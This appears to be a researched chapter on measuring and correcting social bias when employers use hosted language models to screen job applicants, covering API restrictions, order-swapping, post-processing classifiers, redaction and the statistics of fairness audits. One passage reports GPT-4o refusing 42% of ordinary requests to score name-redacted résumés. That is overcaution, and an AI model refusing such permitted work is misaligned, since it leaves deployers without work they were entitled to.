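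The API rejects prefilled answers too. A deployer could once start the model's reply with "Decision:", which left the model little to add except the decision. Prefilling also made some bias tests possible, such as Feng and colleagues' experiment with reasoning that began with a stereotype. Anthropic suggests using an instruction in the system prompt instead, the standing text that accompanies every request, but an instruction cannot guarantee how the reply will begin.

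Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also reject forced tool calls, which require the model to reply by filling in a specified form. This matters less for the employer, because it can still use structured outputs to keep the model's answer in a fixed format, unless its organization manages its own encryption keys.

It is harder to establish how much of the model's reasoning a deployer can read. Claude returns its reasoning in "thinking blocks", some of which are empty. According to OpenAI's API reference in July 2025, its API could return reasoning in encrypted form, which a deployer could send back with the next request but not read. A deployer cannot check hidden reasoning for prejudice, but the loss may be small, because the reasoning that Karvonen and Marks examined showed no sign of the bias in the accompanying decisions.

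### Google's withdrawal of log-probabilities

In a forum thread called *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users reported that requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned log-probabilities one day and an error the next. They could find no announcement of the change. One user found that the feature still worked through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform.

That option later became unavailable too. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer who had been using it reported that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to return the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". Another developer reported that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning logprobs.

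These reports come from users, not Google, but the error messages came from Google's systems, so the feature was evidently off for those models at the time. It is less clear whether the change was permanent or extends to Gemini 4, Google's current generation. One user described almost a year of intermittent access across the two services. A deployer that had built a group correction on these scores would have had to replace it immediately or make uncorrected decisions.

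### Decision models as a partial replacement

While fewer general models offered log-probabilities, providers began to sell scores separately. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a service, built on GPT-6 Luna, for questions with a limited set of answers. A developer can ask for a choice among fixed options, a rating on a scale or a "predicate", which *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes as the estimated probability that a condition is true. The employer could ask for the probability that an applicant meets the requirements of the job.

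The service costs 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, according to *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026). Screening 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10, compared with $800 for the input alone on Claude Fable 5.2.

In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) tested six decision models on 100 records of conversations with an apartment leasing agent. Each model estimated the probability that a record contained an error, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's model was best at separating faulty records from sound ones. Husain and Saha warn that the default cut-off of 0.5 can misclassify records even when a model's scores separate them well. If every faulty record scored 0.40 and every sound one 0.10, a cut-off of 0.30 would classify them all correctly, while the default would miss every faulty one. A group correction also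 requires the freedom to move the cut-off.

The scores may be less graded than they look. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, reports that in Willison's tests OpenAI's model answered yes-or-no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0, while Google's gave values such as 0.92 and 0.05. This seems inconsistent with the leasing test, where moving the cut-offs made a difference. Perhaps only easy questions produce extreme scores. In Willison's published example, the model gave a probability of 0.0 that a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. The employer can find out how graded the scores are for its own task by plotting those of a few hundred past applications. If nearly all of them are 0 or 1, changing the cut-off will not help.

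Google's version came out in November. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, call its decisions "calibrated", which normally means that a condition is true in about 70% of the cases that score 0.7. A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each group. If equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B score 0.7, and 80% of those in group A but only 60% of those in group B are qualified, the overall rate is still 70%. The employer therefore has to check calibration separately for each group, using its own records.

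A decision model also replaces the employer's general model instead of correcting it. OpenAI's scores come from Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, so they cannot measure how close GPT-6 Astra came to a different answer. An employer that wants to use Astra and get a graded score has to estimate the score by querying Astra repeatedly.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service that let customers train their own versions of its models. According to OpenAI's list of deprecations, it is doing so in three steps:

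- **May 7, 2026:** organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the right to start.
- **July 2, 2026:** organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the right to train new ones.
- **January 6, 2027:** the remaining customers will lose it too.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 retire on January 14, 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned in the first days of that month will work for little more than a week. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running. The menu on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* documentation page now lists fine-tuning under "Legacy APIs".

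An employer that has never fine-tuned an OpenAI model can therefore no longer do so, and fine-tuning was the only way to change the model's weights. It cannot train the model on fair decisions about matched résumés, or on examples that explain why race should not matter. It also cannot test a repair by training the repaired model on new data and checking whether the bias comes back.

Deployers can still give a hosted model instructions, but these also need maintenance. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt feature for shutdown on November 30, 2026, and told developers to move their prompts into their own code. GPT-6.2 also changes how the API handles the field for general instructions. An employer that keeps an anti-bias instruction in that field should confirm that it still has the same effect after an upgrade.

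### Why providers restrict access

OpenAI's guide gives no reason for excluding log-probabilities and temperature. Part of the explanation may be technical, since the probability of a final "yes" means little once the model has generated the reasoning that leads to it.

Protecting intellectual property is another plausible motive. Competitors can train a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one, and they learn more from each query if it also returns probabilities or written reasoning. Some features of Claude Fable 5.2 fit this explanation. Its thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and the API has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction". Fine-tuning carries a different risk, because a customer can use it to weaken a model's safety training.

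Even if these concerns are legitimate, they don't justify withholding every score. A group correction needs only one number per application, far less than a full list of token probabilities. The decision services show that providers are willing to supply one.

### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives the employer every control in the table. The employer can read the log-probabilities, set the temperature, write the start of the answer, retrain the model and apply Karvonen and Marks's edit, which no ordinary text API allows. The model changes only when the employer changes it, and applicants' data can stay on the employer's own machines. Using Claude Fable 5.2 normally requires 30 days of data retention.

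*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty, Cuenca and colleagues, 2026) shows how to download and run a small version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with a single command, and uses it to sort a customer's complaint. This copy stores each parameter in about four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Such compression rounds the parameters and may change borderline decisions, so an employer should run its bias tests on the compressed copy it will use.

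Larger models need much more hardware. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 GB of memory for its weights alone, or about 13.5 GB at four bits. A trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 GB at 16 bits or 500 GB at four. The employer can rent the machines, but it pays for them even when no applications come in, whereas an API charges by use.

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. The difference may matter little for a yes-or-no decision about a résumé but a great deal for assessing a long portfolio of technical work. The employer can test this by running both models on the same past applications and comparing their decisions with those of experienced recruiters.

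The largest obstacle to switching to an open-weight model may be the expertise required. Karvonen and Marks's edit had side effects in Gemma-3 models, and they did not test Gemma 4, so an employer using Gemma 4 would have to refit the edit and repeat the tests. Switching alone also doesn't remove bias, since some of the open-weight models they tested were about as biased before the edit as the worst commercial ones.

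If moving a cut-off corrects the gap, a decision service will probably be cheaper than hosting a model. Employers have the strongest reason to use open weights when the bias keeps returning as job descriptions change, because they then need a repair that acts inside the model.

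## Correcting a model that can only be queried

When a language model compares two applicants, its choice often depends on whose résumé comes first. The employer can cancel this bias without access to the model's internals by asking once with each applicant first and averaging the answers. The employer doesn't need past cases, log-probabilities, or knowledge of which position the model prefers. Most social biases are much harder to cancel through queries alone.

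### Asking in both orders

The problem matters more as employers move from scoring applicants one at a time to comparing them, which a growing number of researchers recommend, according to *Fragile Preferences* (2025). *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate of inconsistent judgments ranged from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

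Models usually favor the first option, but not always. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's answer depended on the order of the texts. It chose whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

To see why averaging works, let s_A and s_B be the model's ratings of the two applicants, and β its preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing A are

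A shown first: s_A − s_B + β

B shown first: s_A − s_B − β

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives s_A − s_B, whatever the size or direction of β. A deployer who has less information than the log-odds gets a weaker result. Suppose A is slightly better (s_A − s_B = 1) and the position bias is strong (β = 4). The model chooses A 99.3% of the time when A comes first and 4.7% of the time when B does. Averaging these probabilities gives 52%, compared with 73% for a model without position bias. If the employer gets only one plain answer per order, the model would most likely pick A once and B once, and the employer would have to call it a tie.

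*OSCAR* (2026) found this dilution in real data. Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to differences between answers was 54% as large when averaging over both orders as when modeling position bias directly.

The employer should also allow the model to answer that two candidates are tied. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on pairs of résumés that differed only in whether they included a section on community involvement and interests. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose the résumé presented first. One comparison with Anglo applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. An employer that adjusted the forced choices to remove bias would have been correcting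 an effect of its own prompt.

With more than two options, a single swap is not enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses a balanced permutation for models that choose a score from a list, so that each score appears equally often in each position. An employer comparing three applicants could use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB.

Averaging does not remove bias caused by group cues, because these cues move with the applicant. If s_A is the sum of A's qualifications q_A and the effect c_A of cues to A's group, the average over both orders is

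(q_A − q_B) + (c_A − c_B)

The group bias, c, remains after the position bias is gone. To cancel it in the same way, the employer would have to swap the group cues while keeping the qualifications the same. Researchers can do this with names. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) showed 22 models pairs of résumés twice, swapping the names the second time, and nearly all the models tended to prefer the female candidates. But a real application also contains other cues, such as the applicant's college, hobbies, writing style and perhaps a career break. The employer cannot swap all of these, and some are relevant to the job.

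Subtracting a fixed amount for each group would require knowing the direction of the bias, but Keita and colleagues point out that studies of names have produced conflicting results even on the direction. Some found a preference for White female-sounding names, while others found less favorable advice for names associated with women and minorities.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with eight groups, defined by ethnicity and gender. Eighteen models compared each version with the original in both orders, with ties allowed. Averaging the results from the two orders still left a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the win rates of the most and least favored groups in the average model. Résumés with cues associated with Chinese men usually did best,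 and those with cues associated with Indian applicants did worst.

### Training a small classifier on the answers

To correct a bias that does not cancel, a deployer can estimate its size from past cases. Xian and colleagues developed a way to do this for closed models. According to the theory of post-processing, the best fair decision depends on the probabilities of each label and of each combination of label and group. They obtain these probabilities by asking the language model, and then train a small fair classifier on the answers. For a yes-or-no label, the procedure has five steps:

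1. Ask a multiple-choice question about the label, such as whether a person earns over $50,000 a year.
2. For each possible label, ask which group the person belongs to if that label is correct.
3. Read the log-probabilities of the answer letters, and combine the two kinds of answer with the formula P(group, label | x) = P(label | x) × P(group | label, x).
4. Calibrate the results by fitting a logistic regression to past cases with known labels and groups. This corrects for a model that is overconfident or sensitive to the wording of the question.
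5. Train the fair classifier on the calibrated probabilities.

When deciding about a new person, the deployer asks the same questions about them and feeds the answers to the classifier. The deployer needs to know people's groups only for the past cases.

Suppose our employer wants equal true positive rates, and the fitted rule interviews an applicant when

P(qualified) + 0.2 × P(qualified and in B) − 0.2 × P(qualified and in A) > 0.5

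Consider an applicant with a 48% chance of being qualified and, if qualified, a 90% chance of belonging to group B. The total is 0.48 + 0.086 − 0.010 = 0.56, so the applicant gets an interview. If the chance of belonging to B were 10%, the total would be 0.40 and the employer would reject the same application.

The researchers tested the procedure on five datasets. The last column of the table indicates how much unfairness there was to remove, by giving the gap in equalized odds for the most accurate classifier trained on language models' answers or internal representations.

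| Dataset | What to predict | Protected attribute | Training cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 | 8.3 points |
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000 | Race, five categories | 10,000 | 31.5 points |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race, two categories | 2,000 | 21.8 points |
| BiasBios | Which of 28 occupations a biography describes | Sex | 20,000 | 49.0 points |
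| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Religions mentioned | 20,000 | – |

The experiments tested three fairness algorithms on three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B) and one closed model, GPT-4o. LinearPost is the linear rule of Xian and Zhao. Reductions trains a series of classifiers under a fairness constraint and chooses among them at random. MinDiff trains a small neural network and penalizes it when its scores are distributed differently across groups.

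For each combination, the researchers plotted accuracy against the remaining gap and measured the area under the curve, giving more weight to small gaps. The fairness algorithms generally achieved a better trade-off than a simple baseline that mixes the uncorrected classifier with one that always predicts the most common label. The procedure worked with both GPT-4o and the open models, and more capable language models tended to give better results.

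With the open models, classifiers trained on the answers also did better than those trained on the models' internal representations, even though the answers contain far less information. On Adult, the procedure reduces each person to four numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B's representation has 4,096, more than the number of training cases. A classifier with so many inputs and so few cases easily fits chance patterns in the sample.

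The advantage depends on the amount of data. In a separate experiment on Adult with the Llama models, the four numbers worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 training cases. With more data, classifiers trained directly on the census records did better, and those trained on internal representations eventually did best. A deployer with many past cases may therefore lose accuracy by using only a closed model's answers.

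None of the five tasks was a hiring decision. Xian and colleagues did not compare the procedure with anti-bias instructions, but they suggest combining the two, with the small classifier removing any gap that remains after the instructions.

### Asking the model to guess a person's group

The second step may trouble an employer because it has the model guess each applicant's race. To test whether this was necessary, Xian and colleagues repeated the experiments without the group questions. The trade-off worsened in nearly all cases.

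In the exceptions, the guess added little because it was too uninformative or because the model's other answers already revealed the person's group. On COMPAS, a classifier given the model's answers could identify a person's race with a balanced accuracy of only 65.6% (50% is chance). On BiasBios, the probabilities of the 28 occupations already revealed a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. Adding the group question raised this to 99.6% but hardly improved the fair classifier.

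An employer can avoid guessing applicants' groups if they disclose them voluntarily and the law allows it to use that information. The label probabilities are then enough to make the correction. Without disclosure, the correction will be least reliable for people whose applications contain only subtle cues about their background. Chen and Xiao found that nine models always identified the intended group when the cues were explicit. With subtle cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

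In the example above, two applicants with the same chance of being qualified get different decisions because the model guesses different races for them. A member of B whose application looks typical of A gets the wrong adjustment. In American hiring, such a rule could face the same legal challenge as separate cut-offs, and the employer would have a record of the race guessed for every applicant.

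### Estimating a score without log-probabilities

Xian and colleagues' experiments relied on log-probabilities, which many newer hosted models do not return. Even GPT-4o's API returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so the researchers assigned a log-probability of −50 to any answer missing from that list. For models that return no log-probabilities, they suggested two substitutes but did not test them.

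One is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the true probability of a "yes" is p, the standard error after n calls is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Near p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 calls and 0.025 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Such errors matter for borderline applicants. If the cut-off is 0.54, an applicant with a true probability of 0.50 will get an estimate above it by chance about 21% of the time with 100 calls and 5% with 400.

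If the model answers "yes" in all 100 calls for an applicant, the true probability of "yes" may still be as low as 97%. The raw count also gives "no" a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. Adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" before dividing gives an estimate of 99.0% for "yes" and keeps the estimate for "no" above zero.

Asking one question 100 times about each of 10,000 applications, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost $8,000 for the input alone at Claude Fable 5.2's standard price. With two possible labels, the full procedure needs three questions per applicant, so it would cost three times as much. An employer could save money by starting with 20 calls and continuing only when the result is close to the cut-off.

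Sampling the model repeatedly and counting its answers works even if the provider fixes the temperature at 1, because the answers still vary. For a reasoning model, the count also averages over the different lines of reasoning the model might follow, whereas a log-probability from a single run reflects only one.

The method would fail if the provider fixed the temperature at zero, because nearly every call would return the same answer. Temperatures between zero and one distort the result. At a temperature of 0.5, a one-word answer that normally has a probability of 70% appears about 84% of the time. Calibration can correct this as long as the provider does not change the setting.

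The employer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which takes only one call. But that number is also generated text, and it may not match how often the model is right or how often it would answer "yes" if asked repeatedly. The employer therefore has to check it against past cases. If 70% of the applicants with a stated confidence of 90% turned out to be qualified, the employer should treat a stated 90% as 70%.

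Calibration cannot separate applicants who received the same score. If the model gives a third of applicants a score of 80%, a cut-off must accept or reject all of them, unless the employer chooses among them at random. As with decision models, the employer should also check calibration separately for each group.

### Revising text with a second model

Scores are of little use when the output is a written assessment. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) proposes using a second model as a judge that rates each word for fairness and fluency. The judge is a prompted GPT-4o-mini, and the method needs only text access to both models.

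Raheem tested three versions on sentences with a missing word, designed to elicit stereotypes about gender, race, religion, disability and other attributes. In the first, the writing model proposes several words and the judge picks the best. In the second, the judge critiques the model's word and the model revises it, up to five times. In the third, the model checks its own word against eight written principles. The table shows the average fairness scores for 100 English sentences, where 1 is completely fair.

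| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.522 | 0.557 | 0.527 | 0.532 |
| Judge picks from eight words | 0.573 | 0.521 | 0.511 | 0.510 |
| Judge criticizes, model revises | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Model checks itself | 0.759 | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.653 |

Picking from eight words failed with the small models because they suggested nearly identical words. Criticism worked much better. Results were similar for 100 Urdu sentences.

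These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The revisions stop when the judge gives a fairness score of at least 0.8, and the scores in the table come from the same judge. A high score mainly shows that the model reached the judge's threshold within five attempts. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the writing models, and no people rated the results, as Raheem acknowledges.

In one example, about nurses looking to a new lead surgeon, the judge gave a continuation with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and several with "her" a score of 1.00. A model that always made surgeons female would do well on this test, although it would have reversed the stereotype.

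For longer text, Raheem applied the method to every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 over ten prompts, but the small models' writing became much less fluent. Revision with criticism took about 2.2 calls per word, so a 100-word assessment would need over 200 calls, compared with one for an ordinary request. Revising whole sentences, which Raheem suggests for future work, would take fewer calls.

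The employer could use this method to remove stereotyped language from summaries of candidates. It would not help with a bare "no", because that answer is unfair only if a similar applicant from another group would have received a "yes", and the judge does not have that other answer.

### A fixed adjustment to every token

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model by learning one number for each token in its vocabulary and adding it to that token's score at every step, for every prompt. The method needs the probabilities of generated tokens and a setting for raising or lowering token scores.

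To learn the numbers, they let the model answer many questions and give each answer a reward r. They then estimate how valuable each token y is:

Z(y) = average of [e^(r/τ) / P(y | preceding text) if the model chose y, otherwise 0]

Here τ controls how strongly rewards count. Dividing by the token's probability compensates for rare tokens being sampled less often, so a token sampled with probability 0.25 counts four times as much as one sampled with probability 1. The adjustment for each token is log(α + Z(y)), minus a constant that makes the average adjustment zero. The small number α prevents extreme adjustments for tokens with little evidence.

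The researchers tested this on open-weight models, using mathematics and science questions rather than tests of social bias. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on one mathematics benchmark. On a science benchmark, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a gain of only three answers out of 45. The learned adjustments mostly favored tokens used to format and finish an answer.

The method is poorly suited to correcting a hiring gap because it applies the same adjustment to everyone. Raising the score of "yes" increases the interview rate in both groups. This can change the gap if one group has more borderline applicants, but it cannot undo a penalty that applies to only one group. In written assessments, a fixed adjustment could make a word such as "empathetic" rarer, but it would also do so for applicants the word describes well.

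### Removing cues before the model sees them

An employer that knows which cue causes the bias can delete that cue from the application. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an anti-bias instruction. Five models scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, with each résumé shown under twelve male and twelve female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Instructing the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly reduce the difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of it.

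Removing the names was bound to work in this test, because the male and female versions were otherwise identical. Any remaining difference was noise. Even with the temperature set to zero, identical prompts received different scores about 17% of the time. The experiment shows that these models responded to the name, but it cannot show how they would respond to a real résumé that reveals the applicant's gender in other ways.

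When the software replaced each name with a marker for a private person, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests, so the researchers had to leave the model out of the analysis of redacted résumés. Employers testing redaction should count refusals as well as scores.

Tan and colleagues studied résumés without names. The 18 models could still identify ethnicity and gender very accurately from the added details, as measured by F1, a score that reaches 1 when every classification is correct. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers then removed the details one category at a time.

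| Details left in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.474 |
| None | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to predict ethnicity. The F1 score was about 0.97 as long as they remained and fell to 0.130 without them. But the researchers always removed languages last, so they could not tell whether the other details would have been enough by themselves.

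Chen and Xiao gave all 620 of their résumés the same language entry, but the models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. Software can easily delete a field labeled "Languages", but removing every revealing phrase from ordinary sentences is much harder.

The two studies disagree about whether such details affect decisions. Tan and colleagues found differences between groups in both comparisons and scores. Chen and Xiao found almost none, and any shared ethnic effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Part of the disagreement may be due to the applicants. Chen and Xiao's résumés met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, which left little room for discrimination. Tan and colleagues gave their applicants small weaknesses and counted how often each group received the highest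 score for a job. By that measure, a one-point difference can decide who makes the shortlist.

Some of the details may also be legitimate evidence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robotics club suggests technical interest as well as gender. Deleting the whole section removes that evidence along with the gender cue, and no later correction can recover information the model never received.

An employer worried about a dialect penalty could have a model rewrite every application in standard English first. This would remove grammatical cues but might change the meaning, so the employer would need to check samples of the rewritten text. The model should rewrite even applications already in standard English, because language models tend to favor text they generated.

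### Editing images

Before most of this work on hiring, *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) tried to hide protected attributes by attaching one fixed pattern to every input of an unchanged model. The pattern strongly suggests one demographic group, so the model treats everyone as a member of that group and can no longer use the real demographic cues. On photographs of faces, this produced lower bias than retraining the model, at similar accuracy. For text, however, the pattern consisted of vectors, which a deployer cannot send through a text API.

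*Debiased Noise Editing on Foundation Models for Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) addresses services that turn an image into a vector for the customer's own classifier. The method adds the same faint noise to every chest X-ray. The noise is chosen to hide the patient's sex while preserving signs of disease. When the model's internals are unavailable, the method searches for the noise by comparing the results of slightly different edits.

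The study covered one dataset and three diseases, and the researchers simulated the API with a public model. The two versions of their method gave the best results for pleural effusion and pneumonia. For edema, a competing method was slightly fairer but 8.1 percentage points less accurate. A hospital would have to run the search again on its own provider's model, and probably after each update.

### What an outside correction can reach

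An outside correction works best when the deployer can identify the cause of the bias and change it without changing anything relevant. The order of two résumés meets both conditions. An applicant's name usually does too, although deleting it helps less if the rest of the application reveals the same information.

A deployer that doesn't know the cause of a bias can still correct its average effect on a group, given a graded score and enough past cases, but some people in the group may still be treated badly. In the earlier example, a model added 3 points for a distinctively Black name and subtracted 5 for African American English. If half of the applicants with such names write in that dialect, the group's average advantage is 0.5 points. Subtracting 0.5 points from every applicant in the group makes the group average fair, but it leaves the dialect writers 2.5 points behind and the others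 2.5 points ahead. The employer could treat dialect writers as a separate group, but only if it already suspects the problem and can identify them in its past data.

A correction also cannot restore distinctions that the model fails to make. If the model gives every graduate of an unfamiliar college the same rating, the employer needs other information, such as a work sample or a recruiter's reading of the applications, to find the strongest.

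A fixed correction also cannot adjust to a bias that changes with the prompt. Karvonen and Marks measured a 2-point racial gap in one model with a simple prompt. If an employer had subtracted that gap, a 9-point gap would have remained once the prompt described the company.

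## Checking the repair and assigning responsibility

An employer that had subtracted the 2-point gap would find the other 9 points only by testing the model again with the new prompt. Through a text API, it can swap names, colleges or dialects in matched pairs, reverse the order of two candidates, lower the acceptance rate, or resubmit old applications from people whose later performance it knows. It does not have the access needed to probe the model's internals or retrain it.

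### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the employer interviews about half of its applicants and wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups. By convention, a test should have a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). If the interview rates are p₁ and p₂, and δ is the difference between them, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

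n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 51% and 49%, n is 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases per group. Few employers have that many applicants from every group they need to check. With 100 cases per group, a gap must be about 20 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

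Matched pairs need fewer cases because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. Only the pairs that get two different decisions reveal a gap. If d is the share of such pairs, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, with only group A's version getting an interview in 6% and only group B's in 4%. The gap is again 2 points, but about 1,950 pairs are enough.

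| Gap to detect | Independent cases per group | Pairs, if 30% get different decisions | Pairs, if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 23,500 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 5,900 | 1,950 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 930 | 310 |

If the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, they would differ half the time and pairing would save nothing. Randomness in the model's answers pushes d toward one half. The employer can counter this by querying each version several times and averaging the answers. If chance causes nearly all the disagreement, five runs per version reduce the 1,950 pairs to about 390, but the number of queries stays at about 3,900. Repetition therefore helps an employer that is short of résumés. At 1,000 tokens each, the input for 3,900 queries would cost about $31 at Claude Fable 5.2's price.

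Repeating the same queries does not broaden a narrow sample. Sending 100 résumés 98 times each produces 9,800 answers but provides little information about applicants unlike those 100.

A test that finds no significant gap may simply have been too small. If 1,000 people in each group have identical interview rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4.4 to 4.4 points. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the starting assumption is that the model is fair, whoever alleges bias has the burden of proof, and a small sample favors the company. If it is that the gap is at least 2 points, the company has to show that the gap is smaller. At the same significance level and power, a perfectly fair model would need about 10,700 independent cases per group to pass.

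### How the format changes the verdict

A large test can still mislead if the model's task in the test differs from its real job. In January 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), an experiment that shows how much the task matters. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. In twelve, the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in the other twelve, the chosen person lost something, such as a job or a home. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so men and women had the same qualifications overall.

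| Decision | Women chosen | Men chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable, with gender stated | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| Favorable, with only the names as a cue | 54.1% | 45.9% |
| Unfavorable | 48.7% | 51.3% |

An auditor's findings would depend on which decision they tested, because the results showed a preference for women in promotions but something close to parity in layoffs. The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. In favorable decisions, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. This cannot explain the preference for women, because each gender came first equally often. Most of the models showed no significant differences by ethnicity.

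Rozado also cites an earlier hiring study in which models preferred women when they compared two résumés but came closer to parity when they assessed each résumé alone. The way the gap is calculated can account for some of this difference. Suppose a model slightly favors women over equally qualified men. If it assesses a man and a woman separately, it might select the woman for an interview 56% of the time and the man 50%, a gap of 6 points. If it compares them directly, the same preference could lead it to choose her 56% of the time and him 44%, a gap of 12 points, because choosing one candidate means rejecting the other.

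The documents in Rozado's experiment came from language models, so they may lack the informal cues of real applications. The result about format is more general and is consistent with Kondapally and colleagues' finding that dialect bias grows when a model is given two texts side by side.

The choice of statistic also matters. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes hiring audits by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues, who tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Among other measures, they used the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

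If 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants get interviews, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.90, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.21. The same figures could therefore come from serious discrimination or from an advantage for Black applicants.

Tambe's team then changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. In this clearer test, women and racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the transcripts, or described the district as mostly White instead of diverse.

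That stability contrasts with the hiring experiments of Karvonen and Marks, in which a few details about the company were enough to bring bias back. An employer cannot know beforehand which pattern its model will follow, so it should test with the prompt, reasoning setting, number of candidates and acceptance rate that it will use.

### Searching until a result looks fair

Trying many repairs and keeping the one with the smallest measured gap can select a repair that did well only by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), call this discrimination hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers analyze data in many ways until something looks statistically significant. It can happen by accident, or a company can do it deliberately to avoid the cost of a real repair.

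They trained four types of model on mortgage records from the Boston area, using a standard fairness package to reduce the parity gap between men and women. They repeated the training ten times, each time splitting the records at random into training and test sets. In a separate experiment, they trained models on records from Suffolk County, which includes the city of Boston, and applied those models to a more rural area nearby. All figures are parity gaps in percentage points.

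| Model type | Average of ten divisions | Division that most favored logistic regression | Suffolk County | More rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, yet a company could present it as the fairest by reporting a single split of the data. In the other experiment, the random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County by a narrow margin, but in the rural area its gap was more than twice that of the support vector machine. A similar reversal occurred when the researchers trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee.

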